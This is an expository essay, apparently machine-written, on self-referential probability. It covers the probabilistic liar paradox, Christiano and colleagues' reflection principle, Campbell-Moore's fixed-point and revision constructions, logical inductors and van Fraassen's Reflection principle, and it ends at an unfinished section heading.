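# Approximate self-knowledge in logical induction and exact fixed-point semantics for self-referential probability

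## Why a reasoner cannot know its own probabilities exactly

Logicians and philosophers apply probability to sentences as well as to uncertain events such as coin tosses. A reasoner here is anything that assigns each sentence of some language a number between 0 and 1, called its credence in that sentence. It may be a person, a computer program or an idealised mathematician. If the language contains arithmetic, the reasoner has credences about unproved conjectures. If the language also contains sentences about those credences, the reasoner has to assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities.

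A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly can run into a relative of the liar paradox. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", is true if it is not true, and not true if it is. The probabilistic version is a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a low probability. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) gives an everyday example, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She can't fake this, so she will get the job exactly if the probability she gives to getting it is below 1/2. If she settles on 0.3 and notices that she has, she can work out that she will get the job, so 0.3 is far too low. If she settles on 0.9 and notices that, she can work out that she won't get it, so 0.9 is far too high.

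### How a sentence can mention its own probability

Stating Alice's problem mathematically requires a language whose sentences can refer to sentences. In 1931, Kurt Gödel found a way to do this by using a mechanical rule to give every sentence a code number. A language that has names for numbers then indirectly has a name for each of its own sentences. If we add a symbol P, read as "the probability of", then "P(φ) < 0.5" is an ordinary sentence of the language, with the code number of φ standing where φ appears.

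The letter P has two uses here. Outside quotation marks, it is the function that gives the probabilities the reasoner actually assigns, and inside them it is a symbol in the sentence being assigned a probability. So P("P(φ) < 0.5") = 1 means that the reasoner is certain that its credence in φ is below one half. Nothing so far requires its actual credence in φ to match that belief.

A theorem called the diagonal lemma makes self-reference possible. It applies to any property F of code numbers that the language can express, such as "the sentence with this code has probability below 0.5". For each such F, there is a sentence δ such that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the counting numbers, proves that δ holds if and only if F holds of δ's own code.

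The proof, which Campbell-Moore gives in a few lines, works by substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence that results from writing the number n into the blank of the formula with code m. This function is computable, so it can be defined in arithmetic. Let k be the code of the formula "F(sub(v, v))", where v marks the blank. Writing k into that blank gives the sentence "F(sub(k, k))", which we call δ. By definition, sub(k, k) is the code of the sentence that results from writing k into the formula with code k, and that sentence is δ. So δ attributes F to its own code, and this is provable in arithmetic.

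Nobody has to put the circularity in by hand, then. It comes free with arithmetic and a symbol P that applies to code numbers.

### The contradiction

Two demands on the reasoner are needed. The first is coherence. Fix a background theory Γ, a set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic whose consequences the reasoner is supposed to respect. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, take the following conditions from work by Haim Gaifman in 1964:

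- if Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if Γ proves that φ is false, then P(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ cannot both hold, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Credences that meet all three behave as if the reasoner had divided one unit of weight among the complete descriptions of the world consistent with Γ, and P(φ) were the total weight of those where φ holds. So sentences that Γ proves equivalent must get the same credence. If Γ proves φ and ψ equivalent, it also proves that exactly one of φ and not-ψ holds, so P(φ) = 1 − P(not-ψ) = P(ψ).

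Coherence is hard for any real reasoner to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not calculated the digit. For now, we treat coherence as an ideal.

The second demand is exact introspection, which requires the reasoner to be certain of the precise value of each of its current credences. If P(φ) = x, then P("P(φ) = x") = 1. Epistemic logicians have favored principles of this kind at least since Jaakko Hintikka's work in 1962, but Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, report that critics of a related principle find introspection implausible as an assumption. The argument needs only a consequence of exact introspection, which Campbell-Moore also uses, that for any threshold r, the reasoner is certain whether its credence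 in φ reaches r.

Now choose any number p that is greater than 0 and at most 1. The diagonal lemma supplies a probabilistic liar, a sentence λ for which Γ proves

λ if and only if P(λ) < p.

No credence in λ is compatible with both coherence and exact introspection. Suppose P(λ) < p. By exact introspection, the reasoner is certain of this, so P("P(λ) < p") = 1. Γ proves that the quoted sentence is equivalent to λ, so coherence gives the two the same credence. Then P(λ) = 1, which is not below p, contradicting the assumption. Now suppose P(λ) ≥ p. The reasoner is then certain that P(λ) is not below p, so P("P(λ) < p") = 0. By the same equivalence, P(λ) = 0, which is below p, again a contradiction.

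The choice of p makes no difference. With p = 1, the sentence λ amounts to "the reasoner is not certain of this sentence". *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that Paul Christiano and three co-authors used this case in 2013 to refute an exact two-way match between the function P and the symbol P.

Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory of this strength can contain a truth predicate for its own language, meaning a formula True for which the theory proves "True(φ) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives a short proof, in which the diagonal lemma yields a sentence equivalent to its own untruth and the theory contradicts itself. The probabilistic liar leads to a contradiction only if the reasoner must be coherent and also know its own probabilities exactly. Coherence alone is possible. With p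 = 0.5, a coherent reasoner can give λ a credence of 0.3, provided it also gives 0.3 to the sentence "P(λ) < 0.5". The reasoner is then wrong about itself, because that second sentence is true and it considers the sentence unlikely.

A program can look up the number it has stored for λ and print it, whereas people may fail to know their own credences because introspection is hard. The program's difficulty starts when it takes that number into account. If it reads 0.3 and becomes certain that its credence in λ is below 0.5, coherence requires it to raise that credence to 1, so the 0.3 it read is no longer correct.

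One could try to save both demands by denying that the reasoner should accept the equivalence. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that Alice should not accept it, because a rational person never comes to believe that her own opinions run opposite to the truth. This is possible for Alice, whose predicament depends on a fact about her boss, but Campbell-Moore replies that it does not help with λ, where the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic. Even Alice still faces the problem without believing the equivalence if she gives the same credence to "I will be promoted" and to "my credence that I will be promoted is below 1/2".

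### The same conflict among axioms

The argument above concerns a single table of credences and requires introspection at every threshold. One can also ask which general principles about probability a formal theory may contain. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2024) sets up a minimal theory for this purpose, called RKf. It has arithmetic over the rational numbers, the usual laws for negation and disjunction, a schema that gives purely mathematical statements probability 1 exactly when they hold, and a rule called Necessitation, which lets one infer from a proof of φ that φ has probability 1. The rule also applies to sentences that contain the probability symbol.

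They then add one principle, that if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1. Their Proposition 3 shows that the resulting theory is inconsistent. The proof uses a liar sentence λ that holds if and only if its probability is not 1. RKf proves "if λ has probability 1, then not-λ", so by Necessitation this conditional has probability 1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the added principle, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1, and therefore so does not-λ. A sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1, so λ does not have probability 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ. Necessitation then gives λ probability 1, which is a contradiction.

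This argument needs much less introspection than the first. It requires a reasoner to know when it is certain, but not when it is unsure. The argument still works because its last step applies necessitation to a conclusion that depends on the added principle. For this reason, Cieśliński and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. There may still be models of RKf, or ways of filling in all the probabilities, in which everything certain is also certainly certain. But the theory cannot adopt this as an axiom and so become certain of the consequences.

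RKf also becomes inconsistent if we add either the principle "if φ is less than certain, then it is certain that φ is less than certain" or its converse. We can consistently add the related principle "if it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain". Perhaps more troubling for a reasoner that wants to describe itself, no consistent extension of RKf can prove the general statement that whatever it proves has probability 1, although Necessitation makes that statement true of it. So even a very modest theory of type-free probability, in which sentences can refer to their own probabilities, allows little introspection.

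### What it costs to forbid such sentences

An obvious response is to restrict the language so that it cannot express the liar sentence, following Tarski's approach to truth. A typed language is divided into levels. The bottom level has no symbol for probability. The next has a symbol for the probabilities of bottom-level sentences, the one above that has a symbol for the probabilities of sentences on both lower levels, and so on. No sentence can mention its own probability, because the symbol it would need always belongs one level higher.

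Such languages can express a good deal. Campbell-Moore quotes Gaifman's example of a forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 70% chance that later this evening the chance of rain tomorrow will be 80%. Three levels are enough to express this, one for the rain, one for this evening's chance of rain, and one for the present chance of that later chance. A second design has a similar effect without levels. It treats "the probability is at least r that..." as an operator, a prefix like "not" that can be put in front of any sentence any number of times but cannot make a sentence refer to itself.

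Operators and typed symbols limit the general claims one can express. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) gives the example "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", meaning some credence strictly between 0 and 1. This quantifies over all the sentences Billy might have opinions about. An operator cannot express it because an operator must apply to a particular sentence, and a typed symbol covers only the sentences below its own level. The probability axiom "All tautologies have probability 1" has the same problem. One can replace the axiom with an infinite list of its instances, but no such list can replace the claim that some sentence has a given credence. Making probability a predicate of code numbers allows one to quantify freely, but the diagonal lemma then applies and λ can be constructed again.

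Banning sentences by their form also fails in ordinary cases. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate named Smith who announces that he has no high credence in anything that the next Prime Minister says today. The remark is about a rival if Smith loses the election and about his credence in his own words if he wins, so no rule of grammar could classify it in advance. An operator language can also describe Alice's situation if we add the boss's policy as an axiom, but the contradiction then returns.

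A typed language is more limiting for a reasoner that must model itself, because most useful self-assessment is general. A claim such as "of the sentences to which this reasoner gives 90%, about nine in ten turn out true" should cover all its credences, including those about its own reliability. In a typed language, the reasoner can make this claim about each level separately, but not about all levels at once.

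If the reasoner is a computer program, a further problem seems to settle the matter. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) observes that any background theory strong enough to describe computations can express sentences about the program's credences at any given time, with no special symbol for probability. It gives the example of the claim that you will assign this very claim a probability below 80% at exactly 10am tomorrow. Excluding such sentences would mean excluding arithmetic too. The program is also worse off than the idealised reasoner, because Γ proves the result of every computation that finishes, including the one that produces today's credence in a liar sentence about today's credences. Coherence would therefore make the program certain of that exact figure, which amounts to exact introspection. So no program of this kind can be fully coherent at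 the moment it answers.

### Two ways out

Keeping these sentences means giving up one of the demands. Some philosophers would drop coherence outright. In 2013, Michael Caie used its clash with introspection as an initial argument against the view that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Campbell-Moore prefers to keep the idea behind introspection but restate it with a truth predicate, so that the principle applies only when the predicate holds of the sentence saying that the credence reaches the threshold.

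Two other proposals have had more influence on work about artificial reasoners. One, by Christiano and his co-authors, keeps coherence and weakens introspection very slightly, to the reflection principle: if a credence lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. They proved that there are coherent credences that satisfy this principle without error and for every sentence at once. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, excerpts their introduction, which presents the result as an alternative both to Tarski's levels and to declaring some sentences neither true nor false.

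Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI instead designed logical inductors, programs that revise their credences day by day, are coherent only in the limit, and learn to be only approximately right about what they currently believe. These programs can be run, at least in principle, whereas the 2013 proof shows that suitable credences exist without giving a way to compute them. Whether logical inductors make the exact theory unnecessary for designing AI systems depends on what the approximation leaves out and whether a design would ever need it.

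## The case for exact reflection: probability models found as fixed points

Christiano's proposal grew out of a problem with machines that build other machines. As Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of systems weaker than itself. A program that had to prove its successor sound before switching it on would therefore seem to need a mathematically weaker successor each time. Christiano thought probability might help, because a system that cannot define truth for its own language might still be able to describe its own probabilities correctly. He brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where he, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that one version after another would fail. A version that looked workable came a day after the workshop was due to end, and it became their paper *Definability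 of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

### What the principle demands

The reflection principle applies to every sentence φ of the language, including sentences that contain the symbol P, and to all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Suppose a reasoner's credence in φ is 0.73. The principle makes the reasoner certain that this credence lies between 0.7 and 0.8, between 0.729 and 0.731, and in every other interval that has 0.73 strictly inside it. The reasoner may still be unsure whether the credence is exactly 0.73 or differs from it by an infinitesimal amount.

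The principle also holds in reverse if the endpoints are included. If the reasoner gives any positive credence to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) does lie in that range. This is because, if P(φ) were below a, the reasoner would be certain of that and would have no credence left for the claim. The same goes for values above b. With strict inequalities, the reasoner can be wrong only at an endpoint, by being certain that P(φ) is less than b when it is exactly b. One of the paper's authors, replying to readers of Yudkowsky's announcement, called this a modest limitation, since programmers already avoid relying on exact comparisons between the rounded numbers computers store.

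An older response to the liar paradox leaves some sentences neither true nor false. In the introduction that MIRI excerpted, Christiano and his co-authors object that such a language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. Many properties that matter for self-reference become undefined along with the paradoxes. Intermediate credences are a much smaller drawback, because a reasoner needs them for most meaningful claims anyway.

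The case for the principle is that it preserves full coherence and nearly all of exact introspection. The remaining error is smaller than any positive number for every sentence, including paradoxical ones, and the reasoner does not have to learn anything first.

The principle would be trivial if φ could not contain P, because credences of 0 and 1 would then be enough. A reader of the draft noticed that its main theorem, as worded, covered only sentences without P, although the proof already covered the full language. In the full language, using only credences of 0 and 1 fails on a liar sentence with threshold 0.5, because a credence of 0 forces a credence of 1 and vice versa.

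### Why such credences exist

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof, which treats a complete assignment of credences as a point in a space. The sentences of the language can be listed in order, so an assignment is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. Let C be the set of all coherent assignments. Nothing yet requires the symbol P to match an assignment's own credences, so C includes assignments that are badly wrong about themselves.

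C is not empty. If the background theory Γ is consistent, it has a model, a mathematical structure in which all its axioms hold. The assignment that gives probability 1 to every sentence true in that model and 0 to the rest is coherent. C is also convex, meaning any weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent.

Finally, C is compact, which means that every infinite sequence of assignments in C has a subsequence that converges to an assignment in C. Here a sequence of assignments converges if its credences in each sentence converge. We first choose a subsequence on which the credences in the first sentence converge, then a subsequence of that one on which the credences in the second sentence also converge, and so on. Taking the nth assignment from the nth subsequence gives a sequence that converges on every sentence. Its limit is coherent because each law of coherence involves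 only a few sentences and still holds in the limit.

Let f map each assignment R in C to the set of all assignments Q in C such that Q("a < P(φ) < b") = 1 whenever a < R(φ) < b. Each such Q assigns probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about R, with the symbol P interpreted as R. An assignment R satisfies the reflection principle exactly when it is a fixed point of f, meaning that R belongs to f(R).

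No set f(R) is empty, because one can take a model of Γ and interpret the symbol P in it so that it gives the values of R. The theorem allows this by assuming that the axioms of Γ do not contain P. One reader worried that this assumption could cause subtle gaps in applications, since it keeps P out of general axiom schemes such as those of set theory. Each f(R) is also convex, because if two assignments give a sentence probability 1, any average of them does too.

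Open intervals matter for the last condition, that f has a closed graph. This means that if R₁, R₂, … converge to R, Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and each Qₖ belongs to f(Rₖ), then Q belongs to f(R). To check this, suppose a < R(φ) < b. Because the interval is open and the values Rₖ(φ) converge to R(φ), they lie inside the interval for all large enough k. For those k, Qₖ assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", so Q does too.

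The same argument fails for intervals that include their endpoints. Let Rₖ(φ) be 0.8 − 1/k, which approaches 0.8 from below. Every Qₖ gives probability 0 to "P(φ) ≥ 0.8", so the limit Q does too. But R(φ) is exactly 0.8, so if the map also covered closed intervals, Q would have to give that sentence probability 1.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem finishes the proof. If a map with a closed graph sends each point of a non-empty, compact, convex set to a non-empty, convex subset of that set, then some point belongs to the subset it is sent to. The original theorem covers finite-dimensional spaces, but here every sentence contributes a dimension, so the proof uses a later version for infinite-dimensional spaces. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses an infinite-dimensional version to show that reflective oracles exist. These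 are devices that answer questions about programs able to consult the same device. No program could find the fixed point in this proof, because no program can compute a coherent assignment.

### The verdict on the liar

For the probabilistic liar λ with p = 0.8, any credence below 0.8 would have to rise to 1, and any credence above 0.8 would have to fall to 0, as with exact introspection. This leaves only P(λ) = 0.8.

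Exact introspection rules out this value too, because it would make the reasoner certain that P(λ) is not below 0.8. The reflection principle requires only that, for every positive ε, the reasoner is certain that P(λ) is within ε of 0.8. This leaves open the credence in "P(λ) < 0.8", which coherence sets to 0.8 because that sentence is equivalent to λ.

A graph shows the connection with Kakutani's theorem. The horizontal axis is the credence x that an assignment R gives to λ, and the vertical axis shows the credences in λ that members of f(R) can have. The height must be 1 when x is below 0.8 and 0 when x is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, every height from 0 to 1 is possible, so a vertical line joins the two flat pieces. Self-consistent credences lie on the diagonal, where height equals x, and the diagonal crosses the vertical line at 0.8. Exact introspection would leave only the lowest point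 of that line, and the diagonal would no longer meet the graph.

Yudkowsky describes the resulting state of mind for a threshold of 30%. The reasoner is certain that its credence is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and thinks there is about a 30% chance that the credence is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly above.

With p = 0.8, the reasoner thinks it 80% likely that P(λ) is less than 0.8, yet it is certain that P(λ) is more than 0.79, more than 0.7999 and more than 0.8 − 1/n for each particular n. No ordinary number is below 0.8 and above all these bounds. A number that meets both conditions must be less than 0.8 by an infinitesimal, an amount above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

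This has an odd consequence for the reasoner's beliefs about whole numbers. Γ proves that P(λ) is below 0.8 if and only if there is a whole number n for which P(λ) ≤ 0.8 − 1/n. So the reasoner is 80% confident that such an n exists. But the reasoner is also certain that no such n is among the first trillion whole numbers, and the same holds for any larger finite range.

This breaks a rule that logicians call the Gaifman condition. The rule requires the probability that some whole number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n does. For λ, the first probability is 0.8 and the limit is 0. Campbell-Moore, who credits the observation to the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, gives the version with p = 1, where the gap is largest. The reasoner gives that liar sentence credence 1 and is certain that its credence in the sentence is less than 1.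 But for every n, it is also certain that this credence is greater than 1 − 1/n.

Countable additivity requires the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. It fails here for the possibilities "the first such n is 1", "the first such n is 2" and so on, but it holds in another sense. A commenter on the 2013 announcement showed that every coherent assignment comes from a countably additive measure on the set of complete consistent theories. Some of these theories contain the claim that a suitable n exists, along with a denial for each of the numerals 1, 2, 3 and so on. They are consistent because a proof has finitely many steps and can use only finitely many of the denials. Their models are nonstandard, with extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and if n is one of these, then 1/n is infinitesimal.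 As Campbell-Moore explains, an assignment meets the Gaifman condition exactly when it comes from a countably additive measure over models that have only the ordinary whole numbers. With the p = 0.8 liar, the reasoner assigns 80% of its probability to nonstandard models, and with the p = 1 liar, all of it.

How serious this is depends on what one wants from the credences. The existence proof works for any consistent Γ whose axioms do not mention P, including the set of all truths of arithmetic, so a reflective reasoner can be right about every purely arithmetical sentence and go wrong only in sentences that contain P. Insisting on the ordinary whole numbers also has a drawback. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no probability function that fixes the arithmetical symbols to their standard meaning is definable in arithmetic. Theories of truth face a similar choice. The philosopher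 Hartry Field rejected one that he had called the most successful so far, because adding quantifiers to it led to the same kind of conflict between a general claim and its instances. *Infinitesimally False* argues that he rejected it too hastily.

Still, the reasoner's opinion about n is strange, and choosing a different fixed point would not change that, because the opinion follows from the principle together with coherence. Anyone who adopts exact reflection has to accept that "there is a number" can be likely even when every particular number has probability zero.

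### What a reflective reasoner does not know

A reasoner can satisfy the reflection principle without being certain that it does. The *Walkthrough* reports from the 2013 paper that certainty in the general statement of the principle leads to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows the stronger result that the reasoner cannot assign positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and a reflection principle stated in its own language.

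The liar sentence with p = 1 shows why. Call it ε, so that ε holds if and only if P(ε) < 1. The reasoner gives ε credence 1, so it is certain that P(ε) < 1. Now suppose that P is also coherent and satisfies the principle. Since P(ε) < 1, there is a fraction b such that P(ε) < b < 1. By the principle, P gives probability 1 to "P(ε) < b". By coherence, it also gives probability 1 to "P(ε) < 1", and therefore to ε. But then P(ε) = 1, which contradicts what the reasoner is certain of, so the reasoner must give the supposition probability 0.

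This limits how much the result helps a machine trust itself. The machine's particular beliefs about its own credences are as accurate as open intervals allow, but it must disbelieve the general claim that they are accurate. The *Walkthrough* notes that a still weaker principle might be both true of the credences and believed by the reasoner. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether such a principle could also keep the interesting behavior.

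There can also be many fixed points. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from the philosopher Jennifer Carr in which only self-doubt could stop you doing a handstand, so you will manage it if and only if your credence that you will is at least 1/2. The corresponding self-supporting sentence holds if and only if its own probability is at least 1/2. In the graph described above, the flat pieces change places: the height is 0 to the left of 1/2 and 1 to the right, with a vertical line between them. The diagonal meets this graph at 0, 1/2 and 1. All three credences are compatible with the reflection principle, so for sentences like this one the exact theory determines which sets of credences are acceptable but not which of them to adopt.

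### Letting some probabilities be ranges

Campbell-Moore drops the assumption that every sentence's probability is a single number. Her construction adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. Kripke determined in stages which sentences are true, starting with those that do not mention truth.

To include probability, Campbell-Moore starts from a set of possible worlds. Each world has a description of the ordinary facts and a set of weights, which are the credences the reasoner would have in that world about which world is actual. In Campbell-Moore's example, someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls and tells the reasoner only whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the reasoner puts all her weight on the yellow world. If it is blue or red, she divides her weight equally between the blue and red worlds.

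The first stage settles sentences that don't mention truth or probability, so "The ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the other two. The second stage uses those truth values and the weights to settle that "The ball is blue" has probability 1/2 in the blue and red worlds. The third stage settles that the sentence "'The ball is blue' has probability 1/2" has probability 1 in those two worlds, and later stages continue in the same way.

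At any stage, a sentence ψ may still be undecided in some worlds. Suppose the reasoner gives each of three worlds a weight of 1/3, and ψ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. Then "P(ψ) ≥ 0.3" is already true, because the world where ψ is true has weight 1/3. "P(ψ) ≥ 0.7" is already false, because the total would reach only 2/3 even if ψ became true in the third world. "P(ψ) ≥ 0.5" is still undecided. Later stages add verdicts and never reverse them, so the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where a further stage changes nothing. If ψ is still undecided in the third world at that point, its probability is the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

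Once probabilities can be ranges, "below 0.8" and "not at least 0.8" no longer mean the same thing. Campbell-Moore's liar sentence, λ, states that its own probability is not at least 0.8. λ can be judged true only after "P(λ) ≥ 0.8" has been judged false. That requires worlds where λ is already false, and λ can be false in a world only if it was first true in others. If we start with no verdicts about λ, we therefore never reach one, and its probability is the whole range from 0 to 1. Sentences whose truth ultimately depends on ordinary facts are unaffected. For example, "0 = 0 or λ" gets probability 1 because "0 = 0" is true.

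Introspection can now be restored by restating it with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that P(φ) ≥ r, then the reasoner is certain that P(φ) ≥ r, and likewise if it is true that P(φ) is not at least r. The predicate applies only to sentences that have received a favorable verdict. Neither "P(λ) ≥ 0.8" nor its negation ever receives one, so the restated principle implies nothing about λ. Campbell-Moore shows that the principle holds for every sentence, provided that in each world the reasoner is certain of her own weights. Campbell-Moore takes the strategy from Johannes Stern's work on necessity, which argues that principles about necessity should rely on a truth predicate to move between a sentence and a claim about that sentence.

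The restatement is less natural than it looks. Campbell-Moore finally turns the fixed point into a model of classical logic, in which any undecided claim of the form "P(φ) ≥ r" counts as false. In that model "P(λ) ≥ 0.8" is false, so λ holds, although the truth predicate does not apply to it and the reasoner is not certain of it. The principle still holds because it uses a notion of truth that excludes some sentences that hold in the model.

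The ranges also break the ordinary laws of probability for undecided sentences. The lower end of the range for "λ or not-λ" is 0, and the upper end for "λ and not-λ" is 1. The 2015 construction has no account of conditional probability, the probability of one sentence given another, and Campbell-Moore doubts that one can be added in this style. The construction does satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition for ranges, as long as the weights on worlds are countably additive. So the reasoner does not expect some number to have a property while expecting each particular number to lack it.

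Campbell-Moore intends these models mainly for philosophers who study rational belief and need a language in which people can make general claims about one another's credences. The models also serve as a reply to Michael Caie, because introspection and a non-classical form of the probability laws can hold together in them. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore develops a second version that represents a reasoner's opinions by a set of probability functions. She uses it to argue for imprecise credences, because the usual semantics extends easily to self-referential sentences if a reasoner has such credences, but not if all of the reasoner's credences are precise.

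### Revising without end

Revision theories keep classical logic and a single number for every sentence, but they don't require every sentence to settle on a final value. Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently developed the approach for truth. One starts with an arbitrary hypothesis about which sentences are true, works out which sentences hold if the hypothesis is right, takes those as the next hypothesis, and repeats. Ordinary sentences soon stop changing, but the liar sentence switches between true and false at every step.

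In 2012, Leitgeb added probability by defining a sentence's probability at each new stage as the fraction of earlier stages at which it held. For the ordinary liar this gives 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. We can apply the same rule to the probabilistic liar with p = 0.8, starting from a credence of 0. Since 0 is less than 0.8, λ holds, and its next probability is 1. That is too high, so λ fails, and the probability falls to 1/2. It then climbs through 2/3 and 3/4 to 4/5, where λ fails again and the probability drops back to 2/3. The swings shrink over time, and the sequence converges to 0.8, the value that the reflection principle requires.

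Campbell-Moore continues the process beyond all the finite stages, starting with a limit stage. Her rule requires the limit stage to satisfy any closed condition, such as "P(φ) ≤ 1/2" but not "P(φ) < 1/2", that holds at all the earlier stages from some point on. The rule is restricted to closed conditions because a probability can stay below 1 at every finite stage and still approach 1. No real number is both less than 1 and greater than every other real number less than 1, so the limit stage assigns the value 1, and the condition "less than 1" fails there. The 2013 model uses infinitesimals to handle the same difficulty.

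At the limit stage, then, λ has probability 0.8. But 0.8 is not below 0.8, so λ fails there. In Campbell-Moore's construction the counting restarts after each limit, and at the next stage the probability of λ is 0. It then climbs towards 0.8 again, and the cycle repeats through every later limit.

The probabilities in these sequences are finitely additive at every stage after the first. At limit stages they also satisfy what Leitgeb calls Probabilistic Convention T, which says that the probability of φ equals the probability that φ is true. Tarski's theorem prevents φ and "φ is true" from always having the same truth value, and Leitgeb wanted to show that they can at least always have the same probability. They do at limit stages because "φ is true" has, at each stage, the truth value that φ had at the stage before. The two sequences of truth values therefore differ only by a shift of one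 place, and the difference between their frequencies of truth approaches zero.

However, the Gaifman condition fails at every limit stage. The construction also leaves infinitely many choices for each limit stage, and Campbell-Moore uses a nonconstructive compactness argument to prove that a suitable choice exists.

The limit stages also do not always satisfy the reflection principle. Campbell-Moore describes a sentence whose probability keeps rising to 0.6 and falling back to 0.4 forever. The limit stage must give it some value in that range, say 0.5. But the probability was well away from 0.5 at many of the earlier stages, so the limit stage assigns a probability below 1 to the claim that the value is between 0.49 and 0.51.

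Counting stages has a more basic problem. Facts about the outside world do not change from stage to stage, so after the first stage the probability that a coin lands heads is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Campbell-Moore concludes that these numbers measure something about the meaning of sentences and cannot represent a person's degrees of belief. A second version replaces counting with weights on possible worlds, as in the Kripke-style theory, and can represent beliefs and objective chances.

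So exact reflection and revision, the two constructions that keep the classical laws of probability, violate the Gaifman condition. Campbell-Moore's ranges satisfy a version of the condition but break the classical laws. Of the three, only the 2013 model is a single finished assignment that gives every sentence a number and is right about each of those numbers to within any margin. That is a strong reason to treat it as the standard for what a self-describing reasoner should believe. Christiano and his co-authors close the paper by calling Tarski's result "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision demanded" by complete certainty.

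They also wanted a theory that a machine could use. Yudkowsky wrote that the obstacle to self-modifying programs would not count as removed until someone had specified the theory in computable form and worked through an example of a program using it to modify itself.

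## The case for approximate self-trust: how logical inductors regard their later beliefs

A reasoner that keeps thinking will have different credences later, and it needs some attitude towards them now. Suppose you are sure that by tomorrow you will give a conjecture 90%. Should you already give it 90% today? The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in "Belief and the Will" (1984) that you should. His principle, known as Reflection, is

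Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r,

where Cr₀ gives your credences today and Cr₁ your credences at some later time. On the supposition that you will later give A credence r, you should give it r now. Despite the name, this is a different principle from the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors, which concerns a reasoner's credences at a single time.

It follows that today's credence must equal the expected later credence. If you think your credence is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.3, it should be 0.6 today.

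*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) sets out the standard argument for the principle as a series of bets. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your credence in A will be 0.9 tomorrow, but on the supposition that it will be, you give A only 0.2 now. Today a bookie buys a ticket from you for 20 cents that pays a dollar if A is true, and you agree to cancel the sale if your credence tomorrow is not 0.9. If it is 0.9, the bookie sells the ticket back to you for 90 cents, so you lose 70 cents. The bookie also bets you 35 cents at even odds that your credence will not be 0.9. You then lose 35 cents in every case, whether or not A is true.

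Yet following Reflection would often be foolish. In an example from David Christensen, the drug LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% sure now that you can fly this way. William Talbott imagines someone eating spaghetti who knows that she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires her to be only 10% confident that there is spaghetti on her plate. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, considers a drinker who is sure that after ten drinks he won't be able to drive safely but will think he can. Van Fraassen (1995) compares most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would derange him.

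In one of Briggs's cases, which comes from Frank Arntzenius, nothing goes wrong with the reasoner. Monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories with memories of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains, so your memory stays intact. Once you arrive, you can no longer rule out that you came by sea and had your memories replaced, so your credence that you came by the mountains will drop to 1/2. You can foresee this drop while you are looking at the mountains, but it gives you no reason to doubt that you are there.

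Briggs keeps Reflection for agents who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. This qualified version follows from the laws of probability and a few idealizing assumptions, including perfect introspection. Briggs thinks that an agent who breaks the unqualified rule shows only self-doubt, and that the resulting sure loss does not prove the agent's credences incoherent. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a version amended for cases where the later self has lost information. Bronfman objects that the formal arguments depend on perfect access to one's own beliefs, which seems irrelevant to the intuitive case for Reflection. He would assume self-trust instead. *Evidence* argues that Reflection is too strong for anyone who can reasonably be unsure what their evidence supports, and proposes a weaker principle called Trust.

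### When thinking takes the place of evidence

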